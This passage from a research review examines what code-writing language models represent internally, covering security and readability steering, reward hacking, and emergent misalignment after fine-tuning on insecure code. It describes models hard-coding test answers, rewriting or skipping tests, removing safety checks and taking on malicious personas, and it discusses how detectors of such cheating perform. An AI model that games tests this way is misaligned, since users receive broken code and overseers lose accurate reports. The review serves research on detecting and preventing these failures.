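Both lines work for an ordinary folder name. But the first line pastes the name into a command, so a user who types `photos; rm notes.txt` would also delete `notes.txt`. The second line prevents this by passing the name as a single piece of data. Because the simpler line is less safe, readability and security favour different tokens.

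### Sums, suppression and early commitment

The simplest way for a model to resolve such a conflict would be to add up the contributions for and against each option. The choice between `subprocess` and `os` depends on the logit of `subprocess` minus the logit of `os`, and everything that the layers add to the residual stream can contribute to that difference. Suppose a direction for security contributes 1.5 in favour of `subprocess` and a direction for simple code contributes 2 in favour of `os`. The difference is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which gives `subprocess` a probability of 38% if these are the only two candidates.

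Alternatively, one feature could suppress another. If the simplicity feature kept the security feature switched off, only the −2 would remain, and `subprocess` would have a probability of 12%. Removing the simplicity feature would raise the difference to 1.5 and the probability to 82% under either mechanism, so researchers would have to measure the security feature itself to tell them apart. Its activity would rise after the removal if it had been suppressed, but would stay the same if the two features' effects were simply added together.

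The model might also have made the choice earlier. If it wrote `import os` at the top of the file, `os.system` is a natural continuation even if later activations strongly represent security. Researchers could test this by changing the import to `import subprocess` and letting the model continue. They could also steer the model only after the import to see whether steering is too late by then. A real model may combine all three mechanisms.

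The closest evidence that one goal suppresses another comes from reward models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that ablating neurons associated with harmlessness lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. The researchers infer that these neurons inhibit the opposing goal. But ablation could have the same effect if the model simply added the two goals' contributions together, so accuracy alone doesn't establish suppression.

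In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) provide some evidence of early commitment. They made small random changes to prompts from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether each program works and is secure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder 33B leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder.

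Sternfeld and colleagues then trained probes on the activation at the end of each altered prompt to predict whether the program would work and be secure. The average AUROC was 0.753 for flaws that programmers usually fix by adding a check or cleaning up the input, and 0.674 for flaws that they usually fix by changing one choice, such as a weak encryption algorithm. They suggest that a model commits to the overall shape of a function before writing it, but makes individual choices only when it reaches them.

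Differences in task difficulty can't explain these scores, because each probe covered variants of one task. However, probes that predicted only whether the program worked showed the same pattern, so the gap may have little to do with security. The researchers also sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, apparently after seeing the scores. They propose probing the model while it writes as a better test. If they are right, those probes should predict the single choices much better and the others about as well as before.

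### Why harm can grow faster than gain

Most other evidence on these conflicts comes from steering a model towards one quality and measuring another. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) worked out how both qualities should change with the steering strength α.

They score a behaviour by B, the probability of a desired answer minus the probability of an undesired one. If the steering direction separates the two kinds of answer, then

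B ≥ tanh(kα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the score without steering and k depends on the model and the direction. The tanh function is nearly a straight line in the middle and levels off towards 1, so the guaranteed gain is roughly linear at moderate strengths.

To analyse the harm from steering, Wolf and colleagues consider questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. They assume that steering adds random noise to the logits of the likely answers to these questions. Suppose two wrong answers start with a weight of 1 each, and the noise raises one logit by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5. Because softmax uses exponentials, their combined weight rises from 2 to e^0.5 + e^−0.5 = 2.26, an increase of 13%. Doubling the noise gives 3.09, an increase of 54%, or about four times as much. This extra weight lowers the probability of the right answer and grows roughly with the square of the steering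 strength.

The researchers tested this on two versions of Llama 2 13B by steering them towards or away from harmful and racist responses. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn B from negative to positive, and it modestly reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions. On HumanEval's coding tasks, performance peaked near zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola on either side.

Some invented numbers show what follows from a linear gain and a quadratic loss. If steering gains 0.10α in readability and loses 0.02α² in correctness, the net benefit is

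0.10α − 0.02α²

which peaks at α = 2.5, with a gain of 0.25 and a loss of 0.125. At α = 5 the gain and the loss are equal, and beyond that steering does net harm.

The peak depends on the assumption of random noise. If a direction for readable code also pushed the model towards oversimplified algorithms, part of the loss would be proportional to α. An extra loss of 0.06α would move the peak to α = 1 and reduce the net benefit there to 0.02. The peak also depends on how much the person steering values each quality. In the original example, doubling the weight on correctness would move it to α = 1.25.

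*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the harm differently, attributing it to activations leaving the region that a model can handle reliably. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) cites an experiment in which strong steering sometimes did as much damage as halving the computing power used for pre-training. But *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a steering method that kept over 95% of the intended effect in Llama 3.1 8B while losing less than 10% of performance on general tasks. So a large loss may come partly from a crude steering method, and doesn't necessarily mean that the qualities conflict.

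### Steering towards readable code

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, extended this theory to three aspects of readability at once. These were comment density, the quality of names, and cyclomatic complexity. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a program, and it rises with each branch or loop.

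The researchers took 300 MBPP tasks and paired more readable versions of each solution with less readable ones. For example, versions of a function that reverses the words in a string differed in whether they had an explanatory comment and whether the function was called `reverse_words` or `r_w`. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the activations for the less readable version from those for the more readable one.

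Directions that researchers extract separately may overlap. For example, if the direction for comments is (1, 0) and the direction for names is (0.6, 0.8), adding the second at strength 2 also adds 1.2 along the first. A user who asked only for better names might then get more comments as well. Gao and colleagues therefore chose three directions of length one that together maximise

d₁ᵀS₁d₁ + d₂ᵀS₂d₂ + d₃ᵀS₃d₃

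on the condition that all three are at right angles. Each matrix S records how the activation differences for one aspect vary from pair to pair, so each d points along a line on which those differences vary a lot.

Before looking for the directions, the researchers subtracted the average difference for each aspect, which most steering studies use as the steering vector. If adding comments shifted the activations by the same amount in every pair, this step would remove the shift. The directions therefore reflect how the pairs differ from each other, which may not be how readable code differs from unreadable code.

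It is also unclear how much having the directions at right angles helped. In two of the three models, the researchers added the directions in separate groups of layers, so no layer received more than one. Even if directions start at right angles, later layers can mix their effects. The main experiments don't compare these directions with ones extracted separately.

The theory gives one bound for readability and another for correctness. Both depend on δ, the distance that steering moves the final activation. It grows with the strengths c₁, c₂ and c₃ of the three directions but levels off at a maximum A:

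δ = A(1 − e^−s), where s = √(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + λ₃c₃²)

The λs are constants that depend on the model. Let P be the probability of a favourable answer to a question about one aspect of readability, and P₀ the same probability without steering. Then

log-odds of P ≥ log-odds of P₀ + gδ + h

where g is positive and h allows for harm from the other two directions. For a question about correctness, the bound is

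P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) a(1 + bδ²))

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the question and the model.

The second bound is a ceiling on correctness, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a limit on how far steering can reduce correctness. A ceiling can't rule out a large loss. If P₀ is 0.8, a is 1 and bδ² is 1, the ceiling is 0.67, and steered models that scored 0.6 or 0.1 would both satisfy it. The bound also holds only with a probability of at least 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of answer tokens that share most of the probability. For a question with four likely answers, that minimum is 50%.

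In the experiments, the models mostly judged code that was already written. To measure readability, the researchers asked questions such as whether a program's comment density was high or low. To measure correctness, they asked which of four programs solved a task. Favourable answers about readability became more likely in all three models as the strengths increased, and correct answers became less likely. The researchers highlight these settings, which they say improved readability at little cost:

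| Model | Strength for comments | Strength for names | Strength for low complexity | Loss of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Up to 0.95% |
| Code Llama 13B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.28% |

These losses are small, but they come from selected settings and from multiple-choice questions. The readability scores are also limited evidence, because steering could raise them just by making a model more likely to answer "yes" or "high".

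In all three models, each direction on its own made the readable versions more probable relative to the unreadable ones. This is the best evidence about writing, and it suggests that the directions would also affect the code the models write themselves. But the researchers didn't run programs written under steering, so we don't know how many would have passed their tests.

### What models represent about security

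Wendlinger and colleagues found a direction for security by contrasting code snippets, then tested programs that the models generated. Their main dataset has over 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected code for each of Python, C++ and Java. They studied six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters.

They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The security directions for the three languages had similarities of 0.58 to 0.95 with one another. In Python, the similarity between the security and functional correctness directions ranged from 0.02 in Llama 3.1 to 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. None of these values is negative, so adding the security direction doesn't directly subtract correctness. Any conflict would have to arise in later layers or from the choices available in a particular program.

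The activations also differed between types of flaw. The researchers took insecure snippets with four types of flaw: running a user's text as code, loading stored objects unsafely, mishandling memory and failing to check input. They reduced each activation in Llama 3.1 to two numbers and trained a linear classifier to predict the type. Its F1 score rose from 0.41 at layer 1 to 0.72 at layer 14. However, every snippet was insecure, so the classifier could have relied on what the code was about rather than what was wrong with it. For instance, snippets that run a user's text as code tend to contain the word `eval`.

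The researchers' most striking claim is that models are often aware of security flaws as they write them. To measure this, they calculated the cosine similarity between the security direction v and the activation x at each token:

similarity = v · x / (|v| |x|)

They illustrate this with two functions for storing passwords, one secure and one that uses MD5, an outdated algorithm. The three tokens with the highest similarity were in the secure function, and the three with the lowest were in the insecure one. They don't report how often this happened across a large set of programs, so their use of "often" is based on examples.

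A model computes the activation at the token `md5` only after `md5` is in the text, so a low similarity there could mean that the model detected the flaw only after writing it. To test whether the model represented the flaw when it produced `md5`, researchers would need to measure the activation at the previous token, from which the model predicts `md5`.

The direction might also represent something narrower than "secure code", because the researchers recorded it with a safe and an unsafe snippet side by side in the prompt. A model writing a function normally has no safer version in its context for comparison.

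Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* that using a model's activations separated vulnerable from secure code more accurately than asking the model. This is evidence that the activations contain information about security, but not that models use it when they write code.

### Does steering trade function for security?

Wendlinger and colleagues call their steering method Secure Concept Steering for CodeLLMs, or SCS-Code. It adds the Python security direction at a single layer, at every token of the prompt and the output. They tested it on 91 coding prompts from the CodeGuard+ benchmark. Unit tests checked whether the programs worked, and two tools that search for known weaknesses checked whether they were secure. These are the percentages without steering and with α = 1:

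| Model | Works | Secure, among programs that work | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 53.1 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 → 78.8 | 61.5 → 61.9 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2 → 76.5 | 57.3 → 60.8 | 44.2 → 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 80.3 → 84.4 | 60.0 → 65.0 | 52.8 → 60.3 |
| Code Llama 7B | 68.1 → 65.7 | 57.4 → 62.8 | 42.1 → 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0 → 72.9 | 56.3 → 61.0 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

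All six models wrote more programs that were both working and secure, and only Code Llama wrote noticeably fewer working programs overall. DeepSeek-Coder, which is also specialised for code, improved on both function and security, which counts against the researchers' suggestion that such models typically have to give up some function for security. In Llama 3.1, the share of working programs that were secure barely changed, so most of its improvement came from writing more programs that worked. Its vector may therefore partly represent careful code in general.

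Steering in the opposite direction (α = −1) lowered the share of working and secure programs to 37.1% in Mistral and 47.3% in DeepSeek-Coder, as expected if the direction represents security, but raised it slightly in Llama 3.1 and Code Llama. Random vectors of the same size gave 49.0% in Llama 3.1, about the same as no steering, so the gain at α = 1 didn't come simply from disturbing the model. The researchers tested random vectors only in Llama 3.1.

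A conflict appeared when they steered Llama 3.1 more strongly. These are the results, with slightly lower figures for the unsteered model than in the table above:

| α | Works | Secure, among distinct programs that compile | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 65.2% | 49.3% |
| 1 | 78.8% | 66.5% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 74.3% | 67.4% | 48.4% |

From α = 1 to α = 3, programs became slightly more secure and less likely to work. A program that does nothing also has few security flaws, so this may not be a real trade-off. The same problem was far worse when the researchers started StarCoder2's prompts with a comment asking for secure code. By the measure in the third column, 82% of its programs were then secure, but only 20% of all its programs worked. Models given this comment often wrote only comments.

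SCS-Code had a similar but smaller effect on CWEval, which tests security by running the programs. It raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by about 1 to 3 percentage points in the four models tested. The share that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell by up to 1.6 points in three of the models and rose by about 4 points in Llama 3.1.

### Naming the risk in words

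Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, improved security by adding information to the prompt, without changing the model's activations. In their method, BRACE, one model reads the coding task and lists weaknesses that could arise. BRACE checks the list against a public catalogue of software weaknesses, adds the catalogue's descriptions and remedies to the prompt, and passes the prompt to the model that writes the code.

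This works even for commercial models whose activations outside researchers can't read. Xu and colleagues tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks from the dataset that Wendlinger and colleagues used for their pairs. On average, 21.8% of the programs were safe when the prompt contained only the task, 84.3% when it also asked for secure code, and 95.4% with BRACE.

The first figure is low partly because some of the tasks ask for an unsafe method outright, such as copying text with C's `strcpy` function into a space that is too small. A model that obeys has to write a flaw. In these tasks security conflicts with an explicit instruction, and a single sentence asking for secure code usually changed the outcome. A small trained classifier judged which programs were safe. It was right on 84% of the 142 Python programs that people had also labelled.

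Four open models produced safe code 91.2% of the time with BRACE, but only 44.2% of the time when the researchers replaced the listed weaknesses with random ones from the catalogue. The rate was still 88.0% when the models received only the names and catalogue numbers of the relevant weaknesses. These don't explain how to fix anything, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed.

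CWEval gives a better picture of the cost, because a program has to pass tests for both function and security. Xu and colleagues let six open models try each task ten times and counted the tasks with at least one success:

| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 81.1% | 49.7% |
| Also asks for secure code | 80.8% | 61.9% |
| BRACE | 78.9% | 69.6% |

Gemma-4-31B showed the same pattern on a benchmark of complete web applications. BRACE raised the share of applications that were both working and secure from 33.8% to 42.2%, but lowered the share that worked, whether or not they were secure, from 65.9% to 62.0%. So written advice can also make code less likely to work, perhaps because a longer prompt distracts the model or because extra checks sometimes reject valid input.

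Xu and colleagues describe this as activating dormant knowledge, but they mean this as a description of behaviour and say they haven't identified an internal direction or cause. Naming a weakness in the prompt could add to a sum, change an early decision about the program's structure, or tell the model about a risk it had not represented. The last possibility is plausible for the smaller models, because the list of weaknesses came from the larger Gemma-4-31B. When models looked for flaws in their own drafts and repaired them, only 54.9% of the programs were safe.

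### Why would a model write a flaw that it represents?

Wendlinger and colleagues suggest that a model may give more weight to continuing the text coherently than to security. They cite earlier work in which models wrote more bugs when the preceding code was buggy. But *SoK* (2025) reports that a single insecure example in the prompt did not make models write more vulnerable code overall, although their baseline rate of vulnerable code was already 45%. A whole file written in an insecure style might have more influence than one example.

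There are several other possible explanations:

- The security signal could be present but too weak, like the 1.5 against 2 in the opening example.
- The signal could appear only after the unsafe token, when the model can no longer take it back.
- The model could have given the safe token a high probability and lost the random draw. At a probability of 60%, it would still write the unsafe token in two cases out of five.
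- The information could be in the activations without affecting the choice at all.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by looking at the token just before the unsafe one. They would first check whether the signal is present there and how probable the safe token was. If it is present, they could remove it at that token alone. If the safe token then becomes less probable, the model was using the signal, but other influences outweighed it. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using the signal, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

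Without such a test, calling the models "aware" goes beyond the evidence. SCS-Code shows that adding the security direction changes the output, but the model's own variation along that direction may have little effect. A direction can control an output without containing reliable information, as with gpt-oss's verdicts on its own programs. For now, we can say only that researchers can decode security flaws from the activations of models that write them.

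### How does an unsteered model weigh these qualities?

Steering a model to improve one quality of its code sometimes worsens another, but the second effect may just be damage from the steering. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, correctness falls because the added vector acts as random noise with respect to the question. We would therefore expect readability steering to reduce correctness even if the two qualities never competed in the model. Comparing the readability directions with random ones of the same size would help to distinguish competition from damage, but Gao and colleagues' main experiments don't include this comparison.

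Most choices that make code more readable don't make it less correct. A function called `reverse_words` can be just as correct as one called `r_w`. To study how a model trades off two qualities, researchers need decisions where the qualities favour different tokens, as with `os` and `subprocess`. Averages over whole programs will mostly cover decisions where the qualities don't conflict.

They could collect many such decisions from a model that nobody is steering. Just before each one, they would measure how far the activation lies along the security direction (s) and the simplicity direction (r), then fit

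log-odds of the secure token = w₁s + w₂r + c

If the fitted equation predicted choices on new tasks, the weights would be a first estimate of how much each quality counts. To test whether the weights describe causes or only correlations, the researchers would then change s and r slightly, within their natural range, and check whether the log-odds moved by the predicted amounts. If changing r also changed s, that would point to suppression rather than a simple sum.

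The steering studies on readability and security don't include this kind of measurement. The researchers chose the steering strengths α and c, so the balance between qualities in their results reflects those settings. Without steering, a model's balance could be very different, and could change with the wording of the request or with other pressures, such as the need to pass visible tests.

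## Does a model register that it is gaming the tests?

Suppose a coding agent has to repair the faulty `is_even` function that ends in `n % 2 == 1`, and the tests check only the numbers 4 and 7. The agent could correct the last line. It could also leave the bug alone and add two special cases:

```
def is_even(n):
    if n == 4:
        return True
    if n == 7:
        return False
    return n % 2 == 1
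```

This version passes both tests and is wrong for every other whole number. The user wanted a working function, but the tests check only two answers. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks often rewards a model when the tests pass, so it can reinforce special-casing as much as a real repair. Researchers call special-casing of this kind reward hacking, a term that also covers tricks such as deleting a failing test. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, describes agents that fetched a published fix instead of working one out from the bug report.

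A signal that a model is gaming the tests would have to differ from a signal that its code is wrong. An honest attempt can fail, and code with special cases for the tests can still be correct if the rest of the function works.

### A direction for gaming a metric

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports such a signal in large open models. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers ran Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. Their examples of reward hacking include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution word for word, so these figures don't measure how often the agents special-cased or altered tests.

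The researchers found a direction by taking the difference in means between simple synthetic code examples. To interpret it, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during a speed test. Another described a system for turning aerial images into street maps and back, which cheated by using a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage is about software tests, so the direction seems to represent gaming a metric in general. Goodfire also reports that its probes worked well beyond their training data and caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

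However, both passages describe gaming by someone else. A direction that responds to text about cheating might also respond when a task mentions hidden tests, or when the agent has just written a shortcut that is now in its context. "Know" is therefore too strong a word for this evidence. Goodfire also says the signal "accompanies" reward hacking, which is more accurate. To show that the signal causes the behaviour, researchers would have to remove the direction before the model takes the shortcut and check whether it then solves the task honestly.

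### Is the signal more than the text of the code?

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared activations with the visible code. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B had up to three attempts at a competition problem. In some runs the model could edit the tests, and in others it could change only its solution. The prompts encouraged shortcuts, because with a neutral prompt the model took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs by examining the finished files and test results.

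Their main activation-based detector gives each token a score, using a weighted sum of the activations at two layers, and averages the eight highest scores. They calculated the AUROC only over runs on the same problem, to rule out differences in difficulty:

| What the detector reads | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while the model writes | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
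| 22 simple features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Both | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

A detector that used both sources caught 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of honest runs. But simple features of the files, such as whether the code contained the expected outputs, did nearly as well as the activations. For most of these shortcuts, the evidence was already in the text, so the activations may mainly have reflected what the model had just written. The comparison somewhat favours the file features, because the labels also came from the finished files.

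The timing fits this explanation. On problems with read-only tests, the activation-based detector scored only 0.716 a quarter of the way through the final attempt. Even that early signal could have come from the model's earlier attempts, which were in the context and may already have contained a shortcut.

When a kind of cheating was left out of their training data, the detectors still scored 0.99 if it was a shortcut within the solution, but only 0.76–0.82 if it was tampering with tests. On MBPP tasks set up to tempt a model into cheating, the main detector scored only 0.634, while a version that combined the tokens differently scored 0.917.

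The choice of labels also affects what a detector learns. When Jiang and colleagues counted only successful cheats as positive examples, two activation-based detectors scored 0.30 and 0.65 at detecting attempted cheats on problems with editable tests. The one that scored 0.30 usually ranked attempted cheats as less suspicious than honest work.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, labelled text by which model wrote it instead of by whether it contained reward hacking. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, trained control versions on ordinary instructions, and used sparse autoencoder features to train classifiers to tell the two apart. On versions trained partly or wholly on hacking examples, the classifiers' F1 scores against GPT-4o's judgements ranged from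 0.76 to 0.96. But a classifier trained this way can do well by recognising which version of the model is writing, even in passages where the model isn't cheating.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoided this problem by finding their directions from pairs of sentences on general subjects, without any code. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether they expressed a concept, such as taking an illegitimate shortcut. They then trained two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. The shortcut direction separated cheating from other answers with an AUROC of 0.970. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 0.51–0.57, so differences in these properties don't explain the result.

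Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less closely. In these small models, rewriting a test seems to have more in common with taking the easy way out than with deceiving somebody. However, most successful cheating came late in training, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between earlier and later versions of the model. Comparing cheating and honest answers from the same training step would rule this out.

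### What makes a shortcut more likely?

Wu and Tang's models learned to cheat successfully in three stages. In roughly the first ten training steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new checks. For the next 15 or so steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, which were too hard for them to have much success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message, and this became their main strategy.

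With easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini solved honestly throughout, but the smaller Llama model still went back to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, both models began cheating successfully sooner. A lack of reward for honest work therefore seems to have been a major cause of the cheating.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a related influence inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied in neutral text, which left a direction for each emotion.

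The Decoder describes one of their coding tests, in which the model had to sum lists of numbers within an unrealistically short time limit. The "desperate" direction became more active as attempts failed. The model eventually identified a mathematical property that the test cases shared and used it to pass without solving the general problem. Adding the "desperate" direction made reward hacking more common, and adding "calm" made it less common.

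This experiment provides causal evidence from a much more capable model than most studies of code use. But the direction represents the pressure to cheat, so it doesn't show that the model represented its solution as cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that such representations don't imply that the model feels anything. Stories often show desperate people breaking rules, and the model may have learned that association from text.

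### From insecure code to a bad character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the researchers asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. In two controls summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

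The second control suggests that the reason for the flaw matters as well as the flaw itself, because an insecure answer can be evidence about who is writing. Suppose that 1% of writers are malicious, that malicious writers give insecure answers 80% of the time, and that helpful writers do so 1% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability that the writer is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.45

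If the user asked for insecure code for a lesson, helpful writers would provide it as often as malicious ones, perhaps 80% of the time, so the probability that the writer is malicious would stay at 1%. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect without doing this calculation, if strengthening a malicious character makes the insecure training answers more likely.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, and for each feature calculated

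change = mean strength after fine-tuning − mean strength before

They took 1,000 features whose activation had increased greatly, on average, across several fine-tuned models, and steered the original GPT-4o with each. They kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of responses incoherent. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others were related to sarcasm, and none was specifically about code. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original model give malicious answers, and steering away from it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

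The effect was also easy to reverse on their test. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of the answers were misaligned, and after 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the habit of writing insecure code can partly survive after the wider misbehaviour has almost disappeared.

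Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on bad medical, legal and security advice. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned, and subtracting one from a misaligned Gemma model cut the rate to about 1%. On average, steering with the features they had chosen produced misaligned answers 2–5% of the time, compared with at most 0.2% for random features from the same pool.

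### Does reward hacking spread in the same way?

Wang and colleagues studied whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also takes on a broader bad character. They examined GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of modifying tests, skipping them or hard-coding their answers. They also examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training.

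Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the main test, but both did worse than non-cheating versions on two tests of more specific misbehaviour. They more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks while improving a system's efficiency. In the GPT-4o version, the toxic persona feature was more active than in the non-cheating version, though less active than in models trained on insecure code or bad advice. Steering towards a different feature, which responded to one character deceiving another, increased the number of confident answers given without the required tools. Cheating on tests may therefore strengthen deception more than it strengthens outright malice.

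In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which models that had learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning also became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the misbehaviour persisted in some contexts after further training on human feedback. Anthropic has also used inoculation prompting in training, which adds a statement to the prompt that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable, such as one saying that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still write the same cheating code, but the code no longer indicates dishonesty because the prompt permits it.

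Training a good character doesn't reliably prevent cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. They then trained these models and the original with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with trained characters also learned to cheat. But on short writing tasks that could be gamed, they cheated less than the original after the same training.

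### Is code quality part of a picture of the writer?

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. If so, the model represents the quality of code partly as information about who wrote it. A careless programmer, a teacher demonstrating a vulnerability and a saboteur could all write the same line, but the model would expect something different from each of them next.

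One of Wang and colleagues' results fits this idea. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects, and less than 1% of its answers were misaligned while it stayed coherent. Programmers usually introduce such flaws by accident, so their code is weak evidence of malice. But Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web documents about villains and domination, which were much darker, also failed to produce coherent misalignment. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did produce it, in up to 10.8% of answers. The format or wording of the training data may therefore matter as much as what it implies about the writer.

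Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a general evil character isn't needed to explain emergent misalignment. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the best layer for each combination, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker.

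They also compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary models given a system prompt to be evil. In the prompted models, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was close to zero on average (−0.08), but individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In the Olmo model, the correlation was about the same with the evil prompt as after fine-tuning, so it can't always be used to distinguish prompted models from fine-tuned ones.

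Their best evidence against one shared character comes from comparing misalignment directions in Olmo. The direction after training on insecure code was nearly orthogonal to the direction after training on bad medical advice (cosine similarity −0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues had also found that the model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive mix of features, even though it shared the toxic persona. "Bad character" may therefore correspond to several representations.

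*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o with no safety training.

Results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest a way to combine the character account with Li and colleagues' emphasis on the training data. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%. The models seem to have learned a bad character that appears mainly in contexts resembling the insecure training examples.

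This also weakens two of the earlier findings. Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment remained after training on 10,000 helpful conversations if the questions contained cues related to code, so the quick reversal Wang and colleagues reported may have been less complete than it appeared in their test. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code presented as educational also caused misalignment when the test questions mentioned educational purposes. If the model had learned only that a helpful teacher was writing, mentioning those purposes shouldn't have had this effect.

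Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to behave badly, and the persona features were selected for their effect on chat answers, so it doesn't establish that an ordinary model represents a bad character when it writes a bug. Researchers could test this by suppressing the persona features in an unmodified model just before a flawed token and measuring whether the flaw becomes less likely. They could also compare these features with the direction for secure code that Wendlinger and colleagues found. If suppression had no effect on the flaws, the link between bad code and bad character might exist only in models trained to behave badly.

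## How much of a frontier coding model can be read today?

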